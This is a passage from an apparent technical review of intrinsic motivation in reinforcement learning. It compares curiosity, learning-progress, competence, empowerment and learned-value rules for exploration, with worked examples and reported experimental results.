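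The calculation is easy with two possibilities, but an exact update for a neural network is infeasible because it would have to cover every possible combination of weights. VIME instead gives each weight a mean and a standard deviation. After each transition, it calculates how one training step would shift these numbers and uses the shift as an approximate information gain. It then divides this gain by a typical recent gain, so the reward reflects whether an observation is more informative than usual.

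Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with rare rewards, including one in which a car has to escape from a valley. Agents that explored by randomly varying their movements almost never reached the goals, and VIME did significantly better.

Its main weakness is the approximation. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's belief model with one that represents uncertainty better, and the agent explored considerably more efficiently on all three tasks tested. Images are harder still for VIME, which had an average success rate of 46% in the 270-step *Doom* maze, against 100% for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The difference in rewards may not explain the whole gap, because the agents used different learning algorithms and the VIME figure came from another research group.

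### Disagreement among several models

An agent can get a rough measure of its own uncertainty by training several world models and comparing their predictions. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use five. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

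reward = average over the models of ‖one model's prediction − mean prediction‖²

The models' predictions differ in unfamiliar states, where the models have little data in common, and converge as data accumulates. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, every model learns to predict about 0.5 for a fair coin. After 100 flips, the variance between the predictions is about 0.0025, so the reward has faded, but the squared error of each prediction remains close to 0.25 because the flips are as unpredictable as before.

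The formula doesn't include the actual outcome, so the agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it. Pathak and colleagues used this to train the policy directly by following the slope of the reward, which takes less experience than trial and error. A real robot arm then learned to interact with objects without any extrinsic reward. The researchers also tested disagreement in Atari games with little randomness, mainly to check that it did no worse than earlier curiosity rewards, and it did about as well or slightly better.

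Training five models takes about five times as much computation as training one, and the method depends on the models staying different for long enough. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) points out that large models often converge on the same outputs too early. When that happens, the reward disappears while all the models are still wrong, and the agent moves on without having learned what was there.

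### Tests with and without noise

Jarrett and colleagues propose a way to remove the part of prediction error that comes from chance. In their example, someone bets that a die will land on six and loses. The player couldn't have predicted the loss, but anyone who knows the rules can explain it once they know the die landed on another number.

One network in their agent summarizes the chance element of a completed transition. A second network tries to reconstruct the result from the starting state, the action and this summary. The intrinsic reward combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the summary depends on the starting state and action. Without that measure, the summary could copy the result, and the reward would vanish everywhere. The method gave the best exploration results at the time on a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* with random disturbances to the agent's actions,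 and kept its performance in the undisturbed game. It needs only one additional component, while disagreement needs a set of world models.

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces, returns to learning progress but doesn't store an old world model. Its steps are:

1. The world model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of the squared error.
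2. A second network, the error model, learns from recent records to predict how large the previous version of the world model's error would have been in the same situation.
3. The intrinsic reward is the error model's prediction minus the current world model's actual error.

If the world model has improved, its error is smaller than the error model predicts, so the reward is positive. With pure noise, the world model's error stays large, but the error model learns to predict it, so the reward averages about zero.

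In a small test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both transitions reached zero after about 150 steps. The agent from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from its prediction error, took about 400 steps to reach zero reward and temporarily rewarded the two transitions differently. A method based on the distance to earlier observations kept rewarding the random digits.

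A more demanding test used a car in a valley and measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent visited. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Some of the results were:

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 91% | 13% |
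| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |

Prediction error fell from nearly the best method to the worst when noise was added. Learning Progress Monitoring's performance dropped least, but without noise it trailed four of the six methods in the full comparison. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each figure is an average of five runs and Learning Progress Monitoring's results varied by about 15 points.

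Results were similar in a maze with 2,176 reachable states. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most states when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing still brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, agents using a distance-based method visited slightly more. These results support using learning progress to protect against noise, but suggest that it makes exploration somewhat less effective in environments without noise.

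### World models that learn from text or context

In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) found a case where raw prediction error beat learning progress. Their world model was a small language model that predicted what would happen in a text game. In the game, water turns a seed into a plant, one grown plant feeds a baby cow, and two feed a baby elephant. The researchers did not retrain the world model. A second language model wrote hypotheses about the game's rules, and the system tended to keep those that made the observed results more probable. The hypotheses it kept were added to the world model's prompt.

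A separate small network explored the game to collect evidence, and the researchers varied its reward. One version used prediction error. Another used absolute learning progress, which is the size of the change in a result's log-probability between the old hypotheses and the new ones, so forgetting counts as well as improvement. A third averaged this progress over time within six hand-defined types of event. In the scores below, 0 means that the hypotheses didn't improve on the language model's original predictions, and 1 is the best possible score.

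| Explorer's reward | Moving to an object | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Absolute learning progress | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress averaged by event type | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Rewarding absolute learning progress worked worse than giving no reward on the harder events. The explorer received a reward only when the system had just accepted new hypotheses. This happened about 20% of the time at first and later only about 2%, so most rewards were zero and the explorer drifted into random behaviour. It collected mainly simple movements, and the hypotheses then explained only those. Averaging helped by spreading each reward over later steps. The explorer repeatedly collapsed into random behaviour when there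 was too little averaging, and kept receiving rewards for progress made long ago when there was too much.

The game also suited prediction error because it had no random events, and its more complex events took longer sentences to describe, which made them harder for the language model to predict. High error therefore marked the events that most needed explaining. Levy and colleagues say that this ordering is unlikely to hold in more complex environments. The experiment gives stronger evidence that learning progress fails when the learner improves in rare jumps than that prediction error is the better rule in general.

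Elmoznino and colleagues also avoid retraining the world model, but they rely on in-context learning. A sequence model that has trained on many environments can pick up the rules of a new one from the observations in its input, while its weights stay fixed. Their proposed reward hides one observation from the model and measures how much worse it then predicts everything that came later:

reward = sum over later observations of [log-probability with the observation − log-probability without it]

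They prove that this works when each action is a separate experiment whose result doesn't depend on the current state. In that case, the reward underestimates the information gain on average, but gets closer as the sequence grows longer. For the fair coin, with 100 flips before and 100 more after, the average reward is about 0.0025 nats, half the true gain. Learning progress on the flip just seen is about twice the true gain, as in the coin table.

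When actions change the agent's state, no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions can match the information gain in every environment. Part of the difficulty is that observing the agent's current state improves predictions of its next state even when the environment's rules are already known, and the proposed reward counts this improvement as learning.

The researchers trained exploration policies on three problems made of separate experiments. In one, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function, and some regions gave much noisier readings than others. The policy that sought surprise earned increasing reward during training, but its measurements became less useful, and it ended up worse than random choice. The other problems were the code-breaking game *Mastermind* and a game about how potions transform stones. Without noise, seeking surprise worked well in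 both games and was close to optimal in *Mastermind*. When the researchers made some of the feedback random, seeking surprise again did worse than random choice, while the rewards based on learning progress still worked well.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents built on large language models explore randomly. Raising the temperature or generating more attempts changes how the agent samples from a fixed model, but doesn't improve any prediction about the environment. In their example, a randomly exploring agent studying a new material produces varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious agent predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the one that would best tell the hypotheses apart, and updates them with the result.

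Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether in-context learning could do part of this work. Experiments by Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that it can, at least when the agent's actions are separate experiments. But Amayuelas and colleagues also require the agent to retain what it has learned after the observations leave its context, which a frozen model with no other memory can't do.

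## Expected success and control over outcomes

Competence-based rules, unlike rules based on prediction, start from goals, which are conditions the agent tries to bring about, such as moving a cube to a marked spot. The agent estimates its chance of achieving each goal and uses these estimates to decide which one to attempt. It may choose the goal it is most likely to achieve, one it achieves about half the time, or the one where its success rate is changing fastest.

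### Estimating the chance of success

The simplest estimate of expected success is the share of recent attempts that succeeded. *Control What You Can: Intrinsically Motivated Task-Planning Agent* (Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić et al., 2019) uses the last ten attempts. If the true chance is 50%, this estimate is typically off by about 16 percentage points. With 100 attempts, the typical error falls to 5 points, but the oldest attempts may date from when the agent was much less skilled.

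An agent can also adjust a running estimate after each attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose η is 0.1 and the agent has just mastered a goal for which its estimate was 0. After 10 successes in a row the estimate is 0.65, and after 20 it is 0.88. A higher η lets the estimate catch up faster but makes it jump more after each lucky or unlucky result.

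Exploration also distorts the estimate of success, because an agent that adds random variation to its movements will sometimes fail at things it can do. In *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018), the simulated robot therefore spends a tenth of its episodes testing itself without the added variation.

### From estimates to choices

An agent that always picks the goal it is most likely to achieve practises what it already does well. If it starts with an estimate of 0 for every goal, the first goal it achieves will then have the highest estimate, and the agent may never try the others. This rule suits an agent that has to perform reliably, but not one that is supposed to learn.

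Many learning agents favour goals of middling difficulty. A simple way to score goals for this is p(1 − p), where p is expected success. The score is highest, at 0.25, for a goal that the agent achieves half the time. It falls to 0.09 for a goal that the agent achieves 10% or 90% of the time, and to 0 for one that it always or never achieves.

The score is the same for a half-learned skill and a coin toss. Suppose an agent hits a target with half of its throws and can also try to make a fair coin land heads. Both goals score 0.25. If practice raises its throwing accuracy to 90%, the score for throwing drops to 0.09 while the coin's stays at 0.25, so the agent stops throwing and keeps tossing the coin. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) warn that every measure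 of intermediate difficulty has this weakness in a partly random environment, and they recommend measuring progress instead.

Competence progress is the recent success rate minus an earlier one. Most designs use its absolute value, so that a falling success rate also attracts practice. Five goals with invented success rates illustrate how the rules differ:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate (p) | p(1 − p) | Size of change |
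|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mastered skill | 0.98 | **0.98** | 0.02 | 0 |
| A half-learned skill | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.25** | **0.20** |
| A skill the agent is forgetting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| A coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.25** | 0 |
| An impossible goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent can practise a skill it has mastered, one it has half learned, or one it is forgetting, or it can try to get heads on a coin toss. If it chooses the goal it is most likely to achieve, it repeats the mastered skill. If it prefers goals of medium difficulty, it has no preference between the half-learned skill and the coin toss. If it chooses goals in proportion to how much its success rate is changing, whether up or down, it spends two thirds of its attempts on the half-learned skill and one third on the skill it is forgetting.

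The coin scores zero on progress only if the agent knows its success rates exactly. Blaes and colleagues tested a simulated agent that had to estimate them. Its walled arena contained a tool, a heavy object that moved only with the tool's help, an object that drifted about at random, and an object that responded in only half of the trials. The agent chose tasks mainly by the absolute change in its success rate, with a small bonus for surprising events. It first practised moving itself, then turned to the tool and the unreliable object, and later to the heavy object. Once its progress had levelled off, the agent gave most of its attention to the unreliable object.

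This follows from their formula. The estimated success rate covers the last ten attempts, so each new attempt replaces the one made ten attempts before. If the two outcomes differ, the estimate moves by 0.1. For a goal with a steady success rate p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average measured change is 0.2 × p(1 − p), which is 0.05 for the unreliable object and 0.004 for a task with 98% success. When there is nothing left to learn, this version of the progress rule therefore behaves like the middling-difficulty rule. The distraction did little harm in the experiment because the agent had already learned to control everything it could.

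### A simulated arm with eight objects

Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2013), in *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?*, compared a wide range of selection signals on a simulated two-joint robot arm. The arm faced eight objects, and touching each one was a separate task. In preliminary tests, two tasks took fewer than 2,000 trials to learn and two took more than 20,000. The other four objects were out of reach.

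Each object had its own controller, which learned from a reward of 1 for touching that object. At the start of a trial, a selector picked one controller, which had 20 steps to reach its object. The selector kept a running value for each task, based on the intrinsic reward that the task had recently produced, and chose by softmax. The temperature was 0.01 in most versions, so a task with a value 0.05 higher than another's was about 150 times as likely to be picked.

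Santucci and colleagues varied the intrinsic reward and counted the trials until the arm averaged 95% success on the four reachable objects. They ran each version 180 times, for 400,000 trials per run. The best reward used a predictor that received only the identity of the chosen task and estimated the probability P that the arm would succeed. The selector received a reward of 1 − P if the arm touched the object and 0 if it missed. With this reward, the arm reached 95% in about 130,000 trials on average, and in about 50,000 in the best run.

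A selector that picked tasks at random ended at 93%, short of the target. A selector rewarded for errors in predicting the next state of the world did slightly worse, at 91%. These errors could be large whichever object the arm was reaching for, so the selector kept choosing the unreachable objects as well. Each reachable object got about one eighth of the trials, as under random choice, which was enough practice for the easy tasks but too little for the hard ones.

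The successful signal matched the arm's skill much more closely. If the true chance of success is p and the predicted chance is P, the signal averages p(1 − P). It is zero for an unreachable object because p is zero. As the arm improves, the prediction lags, so with a true chance of 60% and a predicted chance of 30%, the signal averages 0.42. The signal fades when both chances are close to 1, and the selector moves on to another task.

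Other predictors of success also received the arm's position and, in some versions, its planned movement. Those trained with a simple error-correcting rule never fully learned to predict success on the easy tasks, so the reward for these tasks faded too slowly and the arm kept going back to objects it had mastered. Those trained by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it, learned to predict a touch before the arm could reliably achieve one, so the reward for the hard tasks disappeared too early.

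| Source of the selector's reward | When the reward faded | What the arm seemed to like | Success on reachable objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting success from the task alone | As the arm mastered the task | Whatever it was still learning | 95% after about 130,000 trials |
| Error in predicting success step by step, temporal-difference training | Before the arm had mastered the hard tasks | All reachable objects about equally | 95%, but more slowly |
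| Error in predicting success step by step, simple training | Long after the arm had mastered the easy tasks | Easy objects | Below 95% after 400,000 trials |
| Error in predicting the next state of the world | Without regard to the arm's skill | Nothing in particular | 91% after 400,000 trials |
| None (random selection) | No reward | Nothing in particular | 93% after 400,000 trials |

The objects and the arm were the same throughout. The difference was how quickly a predictor learned, though an observer might have concluded that one arm preferred easy targets and another hard ones. Even the most successful arm went back to choosing almost at random once it had mastered all four tasks, because no task produced a reward any more.

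Santucci and colleagues also rewarded the selector for reductions in each kind of error. They measured each reduction by comparing the average error over 40 time steps with the average over the next 40. The task-only predictor was again the best, but it needed about 150,000 trials even with its most favourable learning rate. The slow-fading predictors improved considerably, because a constant error shows no progress and so earns no reward. Progress in predicting the world was the worst of these signals, and even its best run only matched random selection.

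These results favour signals tied to skill over signals tied to general prediction, at least when the aim is to acquire skills. They are weaker evidence that error works better than progress. The best-performing signal averages p(1 − p), the middling-difficulty score, once its predictions are accurate. It would therefore stay high on a task whose outcome was like a coin toss, but none of the eight tasks was like that. Santucci and colleagues note that an error signal may never disappear when success depends partly on chance.

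### SAGG-RIAC, GoalGAN and CURIOUS

The arm had a fixed list of eight tasks, but a robot that can move its hand to any point in a room has infinitely many goals and cannot keep a separate record for each. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) addresses this with a system called Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (SAGG-RIAC). The system divides the space of possible goals into regions, splits them further as it gains experience, and favours the regions where the robot's competence is changing most.

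Choosing goals rather than movements also avoids some wasted practice. Baranes and Oudeyer give the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions. They tested SAGG-RIAC on an arm with many joints, a four-legged robot learning to walk in any direction, and an arm controlling a fishing rod with a flexible line. Choosing goals by competence progress was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random, and it led the robots from simple goals to more complex ones. It also identified which parts of the goal space the robots could not reach.

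GoalGAN, which Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses middling difficulty instead. It repeats four steps:

1. A neural network called the generator proposes goals, such as positions for a robot to reach. These make up two thirds of the practice set, and older goals make up the rest so that the robot doesn't forget them.
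2. The robot practises the goals, with a reward only when it reaches one.
3. The system calculates the success rate for each goal and labels those between 10% and 90% as suitable.
4. A second network learns to recognise suitable goals, and the generator learns to produce goals that this network accepts.

Moving the lower limit anywhere between 0 and 25%, or the upper limit anywhere between 75% and 100%, made little difference.

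In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to reach any point in a U-shaped maze. It learned slowly when the researchers drew goals uniformly, because most goals were impossible or still too hard and gave no reward. Rewarding the robot for getting closer to the goal did not help, and it settled into standing still. With GoalGAN, the practice goals spread through the maze as the robot improved. Only about 20% of these goals were suitable at any time, but the robot learned almost as fast as with a much less efficient method that tested random goals and kept only the suitable ones. In a simpler maze with several paths, a moving point could reach 1.4% of the possible goals after the first round and 98% after 100 rounds.

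GoalGAN also learned faster than SAGG-RIAC in the robot tests. Florensa and colleagues explain that SAGG-RIAC kept adding regions where it already had many, which led to more practice there and slowed its spread into new areas. But they had adapted SAGG-RIAC to their own set-up, so the comparison is not a neutral test of choosing goals by learning progress against choosing goals of intermediate difficulty. They also assume that a robot can learn to reach any reachable goal reliably. This is reasonable in a maze, but it excludes cases like the coin toss, where practice cannot make success reliable.

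Later research suggests that goals of intermediate difficulty may not be the best target. According to the survey by Colas and colleagues, a variant of GoalGAN that proposes goals of every difficulty in equal numbers seems more stable and seems to do better on complex tasks.

CURIOUS returns to competence progress, but over a few kinds of goal that its designers define in advance. A simulated robot arm faces two cubes on a table. It can try to move its gripper to a point, push a cube to a spot, lift a cube to a position, or stack one cube on the other. Each of these is a module, and the exact position varies from attempt to attempt. From its self-tests the robot computes:

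competence = share of successes in the last l tests

progress = competence now − competence l tests ago

probability of choosing a module = ε ÷ N + (1 − ε) × |progress| ÷ (sum of |progress| over all modules)

Here l is the number of tests in the window, N is the number of modules, and ε is the share of choices made at random. If ε is 0.2 and the absolute progress on four modules is 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the robot chooses them with probabilities of 65%, 25%, 5% and 5%. The random choices let it detect when a module that was too hard has become learnable. CURIOUS also uses these probabilities to choose which module to train on when it replays stored experience.

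The robot mastered its gripper first, then pushing, then lifting and stacking. After about 80,000 episodes in one run, it began to fail at lifting, which it had already mastered. The formula uses the absolute value of the change in success rate, so the decline counted as progress and the robot practised lifting more. Colas and colleagues tested this response by shifting the robot's perception of one cube partway through training. Robots that chose modules by progress took 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of their earlier performance, while robots that chose at random took 78,000.

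The team then added four or seven impossible modules, in which the robot had to push cubes that were out of reach and moved at random. Both groups learned more slowly, but the advantage of choosing by progress grew with the number of impossible modules. These modules are relatively easy to ignore because the robot's success rate stays at zero, so it measures no progress. Blaes and colleagues' unreliable object was harder to ignore because it sometimes worked.

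### When impossible goals do little harm

*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) found that an agent can still learn when most of its attempts are at impossible goals. The agent explored the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation that can offer hundreds of possible actions at each step. Its 14 real goals ranged from opening the freezer to producing ice and steam. One version of the agent also received 100 nonsense goals, each involving a substance with a made-up name. This version picked at random from all 114 goals, so about 88% of its attempts were at impossible ones.

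That agent scored an average of 67.7 out of 100 on the real goals, against 71.9 for a standard agent that picked at random from goals it had already achieved. The difference was not statistically significant, but each version had only ten runs and scores varied by about 16 points between runs, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. On the goals that involved water, the agent scored 42.0, against 50.5 for the standard agent.

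The agents could learn from failed attempts. After each episode, a helper program listed the real goals the agent had achieved, and the agent trained on those. While looking for a nonexistent substance, it might turn on the sink and learn how to get water. Nonsense goals still led the agent to act in varied ways, which was most of what it needed. An agent without the helper's feedback scored only 4.2, though it also used a simpler memory.

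CURIOUS also learns from goals that the robot achieves by accident, yet impossible modules slowed it down, probably in part because they used up training as well as practice. Robots that chose modules at random also spent replayed experience on ones they could never master. In the text game, the agent never achieved a nonsense goal, so it had no stored success to replay.

Selecting goals by their success rate can improve an agent's performance. Teodorescu and colleagues weighted one agent's goals by success rate, with the weight highest at 50% and falling towards a small minimum on either side. This agent scored 87.3, while an otherwise identical agent that picked goals uniformly scored 77.8. On the goals that involved water, the scores were 76.4 and 55.5, but these varied widely between runs.

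### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

Language makes it easy to state an enormous number of goals, most of which an agent will rarely or never try. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent built on a small language model (248 million parameters) in a text game called Little-Zoo. The agent can pick things up, water plants to grow them, and feed animals to make them grow. Each of the 25,000 goals consisted of an instruction and a set of available objects. About 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants that feed its prey. Only about 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

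Over 500,000 episodes, uniform choice would give each goal about 20 attempts, too few to track a changing success rate goal by goal. MAGELLAN learns to predict success from the wording of the goal. A second copy of the language model reads the goal, and a small network turns its internal representation into a probability of success. Both train on the results of recent episodes. The system also stores earlier versions of this predictor and computes:

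progress on a goal = |predicted success now − predicted success from an earlier version|

A result on one goal also changes the predictions for similar goals, so growing one herbivore can raise the expected success for another that the agent has never tried to grow. The agent chooses some goals at random and the rest in proportion to their estimated progress. The random share falls from 100% to 20% during training.

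Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals uniformly at random, with a method that tracked each goal separately, and with one that tracked expert-defined groups of goals. Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in every category. The agent learned faster with the expert groups, but one group contained all the impossible goals, which made them easy to avoid. MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average for goals left out of training, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately, which assumed zero success on any new goal.

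The researchers also replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was learning to grow carnivores when this happened, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and the agent kept improving. If the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and the agent found new learnable goals sooner with the expert groups. Little-Zoo has no random events, so these results do not show whether MAGELLAN could ignore a goal that succeeds by chance.

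### Empowerment

Reaching chosen goals is only one meaning of competence. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) match computational rules to four meanings that psychologists have given the term: causing an effect, using a skill, performing a task well, and becoming more capable. For the first, they suggest the RIDE method, which rewards an agent for how much its action changes the features of the environment that it can influence. This reward is divided by the square root of the number of visits to the resulting state.

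Empowerment measures the influence that an agent could have, whether or not it uses it. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. For an agent in state s it is:

empowerment(s) = max over p(A) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is what it observes afterwards. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that observation before the action is known, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference, called mutual information, is large when different actions reliably lead to different results. The formula takes the maximum of this difference over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions.

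On an open floor, an agent that can step in four directions has four distinct outcomes and an empowerment of 2 bits. In a corner, two of the steps run into walls and leave it where it was, so it has three distinct outcomes, or 1.58 bits. In a sealed cell its empowerment is 0. Empowerment is also 0 for an agent that can only toss a fair coin with either hand, because the choice of hand doesn't reduce the one bit of uncertainty about the result. Empowerment therefore avoids the problem with p(1 − p), which is highest for a fair coin.

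An agent that learns a set of skills can apply the same idea to them. Lintunen and colleagues describe Variational Intrinsic Control, which rewards the choice of a skill by:

reward = log q(skill | start, end) − log p(skill | start)

Here q is the probability that a trained network assigns to the correct skill given the start and end states, and p is the probability that the agent chooses that skill. The reward is higher when the skill's outcome is easy to recognise and the agent doesn't choose the skill too often.

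This reward can keep an agent practising skills it has already mastered. Suppose an agent chooses equally among four skills. It has mastered two, whose results the network always recognises. The other two still produce aimless movement, which the network identifies no better than chance. With logarithms to base 2, each mastered skill earns 2 bits and each unlearned one earns 0, so the agent shifts its choices towards the mastered pair. When each mastered skill takes up 45% of the agent's attempts, it still earns 1.15 bits, while each unlearned skill earns nothing and gets only 5% of the attempts. The second term of the formula spreads choices between the two mastered skills but gives the agent no reason to practise the unlearned ones.

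The same can happen with places. An agent usually has to estimate empowerment from its own model. In unfamiliar surroundings the model may not yet distinguish the results of different actions, so the estimate is low even if the agent could gain a great deal of control with practice. The agent may then be reluctant to leave familiar ground, which an observer might mistake for caution or contentment. These effects follow from the formulas, but Lintunen and colleagues did not test them in experiments.

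One remedy is to choose skills independently of the reward. Diversity Is All You Need, a related method, also rewards recognisable skills but picks among them uniformly at random, so each gets the same amount of practice on average. Its simulated agents learned to run, walk, hop and flip without any task reward.

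## Learned value and the lasting effect of early results

Learned value takes into account the reward from a success, which competence-based rules ignore. But the agent estimates values from its own results, and its choices determine which results it gets. If an option gives poor results early on, the agent may stop choosing it and never find out that it was better than those results suggested.

### Turning results into values

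The simplest learned value is the average of the rewards an option has paid. The agent doesn't need to store every reward, because it can update the average as it goes:

new value = old value + (1/n) × (reward − old value)

Here n is the number of times the agent has chosen the option, including this time. The first reward replaces the starting value, while the hundredth moves the value by only 1% of the difference between the reward and the old value.

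Many agents replace 1/n with a constant step size α, as in the running estimate of expected success. Recent rewards then count most. With α = 0.1, each reward loses 90% of its weight over the next 22 trials. A constant step size suits an environment whose rewards change, but the learned value keeps fluctuating even if the environment stays the same.

When a reward comes several steps after the actions that led to it, the agent can use temporal-difference learning. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard error term:

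error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state

The discount factor γ is below 1. After each step, the agent adds α times the error to the value of the current state. Suppose a corridor has three rooms, and leaving the last one gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first trip raises only the last room's value, to 0.5. The second trip raises the middle room's value to 0.225, and the third raises the first room's to about 0.10. Mistaken values spread backwards in the same way, so one misleading result can lead an agent to avoid a whole route.

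### Turning values into choices

Researchers usually study this step in bandit problems, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, and no choice affects what the options pay later. Four common rules are:

- Greedy choice picks the option with the highest learned value, Q(a).
- Epsilon-greedy choice picks at random with probability ε and greedily otherwise.
- The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the option with the highest Q(a) + C × √(ln t ÷ N(a)), where t is the number of choices so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has chosen option a, and C is a constant.
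- Thompson sampling draws one plausible value at random from the agent's beliefs about each option, then picks the option with the highest draw.

UCB's second term resembles a count bonus, but it depends on the total number of choices as well as the option's own count. When the agent stops choosing an option, that option's score slowly rises until the agent tries it again.

Thompson sampling needs a probability distribution for each option. If an option either succeeds or fails, and the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely, its belief after s successes and f failures is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. The distribution narrows as results accumulate, so a clearly worse option seldom gets the highest draw.

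### Abandoning the better option

Suppose a risky option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, while a safe option always pays 0.5. A greedy agent starts on the risky option and leaves only when its average falls below 0.5. The risky option pays more on average, but the agent will permanently abandon it with probability 2/3.

This follows from the risky option's lead, which is its successes minus its failures. The lead starts at 0, rises by 1 with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 with probability 0.4, so it is a random walk. The average is below 0.5 exactly when failures outnumber successes, so the agent leaves when the lead first reaches −1.

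Let h be the probability that the walk ever falls one step below its current position. With probability 0.4 it does so immediately. With probability 0.6 it first rises one step, and then has to fall two steps, one after the other. Each of those falls has probability h, so:

h = 0.4 + 0.6 × h²

The solutions are h = 1 and h = 2/3. The lead grows by an average of 0.2 per trial, so in the long run it must rise. If h were 1, the lead would be certain to fall below every level it reached and would sink without limit, so h must be 2/3.

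Agents that abandon the risky option usually do so early. An agent abandons it after the first trial with probability 0.4, and within seven trials with probability 0.57. The option's learned value then stays below 0.5 because the agent gets no new results to correct it. In the long run, two out of three of these agents abandon the risky option and earn 0.5 per choice instead of 0.6.

A constant step size makes this worse. With α at 0.1, seven failures in a row bring even a value of 1 down to 0.48. An agent that keeps choosing the risky option will eventually have such a run, so it always ends up choosing the safe one.

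The problem extends beyond this example. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) concludes from earlier proofs that greedy agents typically have some chance of failing permanently in ordinary bandit problems. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that a greedy agent can also get permanently stuck on a decoy in problems where the result of one option gives information about others.

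### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. The greedy agent in the example only compares averages, though an observer may attribute its choices to risk aversion or resistance to change.

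The bias arises because an agent keeps choosing an option it overestimates and soon corrects the error, but stops choosing an option it underestimates and so keeps the error. In the example, bad luck can't lower the agent's estimate of the safe option, so the lasting errors are all underestimates of the risky one.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more samples bring the expected final average down to about 0.17, but if they average −1, the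 one extra sample only brings it up to −0.67.

Even a learner who updates beliefs perfectly is still subject to some of the effect. Denrell proves that such learners' beliefs are correct on average, but that more than half of them will underestimate the option if payoffs and prior beliefs follow bell curves and good early results lead them to sample more. The average is correct because a minority with high estimates balances the majority.

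*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another way that early results can do lasting harm, in which neural-network agents fit their first experiences too closely and then learn badly from later ones. Such an agent went on to collect data that were good enough to learn from, but it could not make use of them. More exploration would not fix this problem, whereas the greedy agent in the example only needs more trials of the risky option.

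### Optimism and forced trials

One remedy is to start with a flattering estimate. A high starting value isn't enough if the agent uses plain averages, because the first reward overwrites it. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, instead add imaginary results that stay in the average:

value = (successes + a) ÷ (trials + b)

Here a is the number of imaginary successes and b the number of imaginary trials. If the risky option gets m imaginary successes in m imaginary trials, its real failures must outnumber its real successes by m + 1 before the agent leaves. The walk falls m + 1 steps with probability (2/3)^(m + 1).

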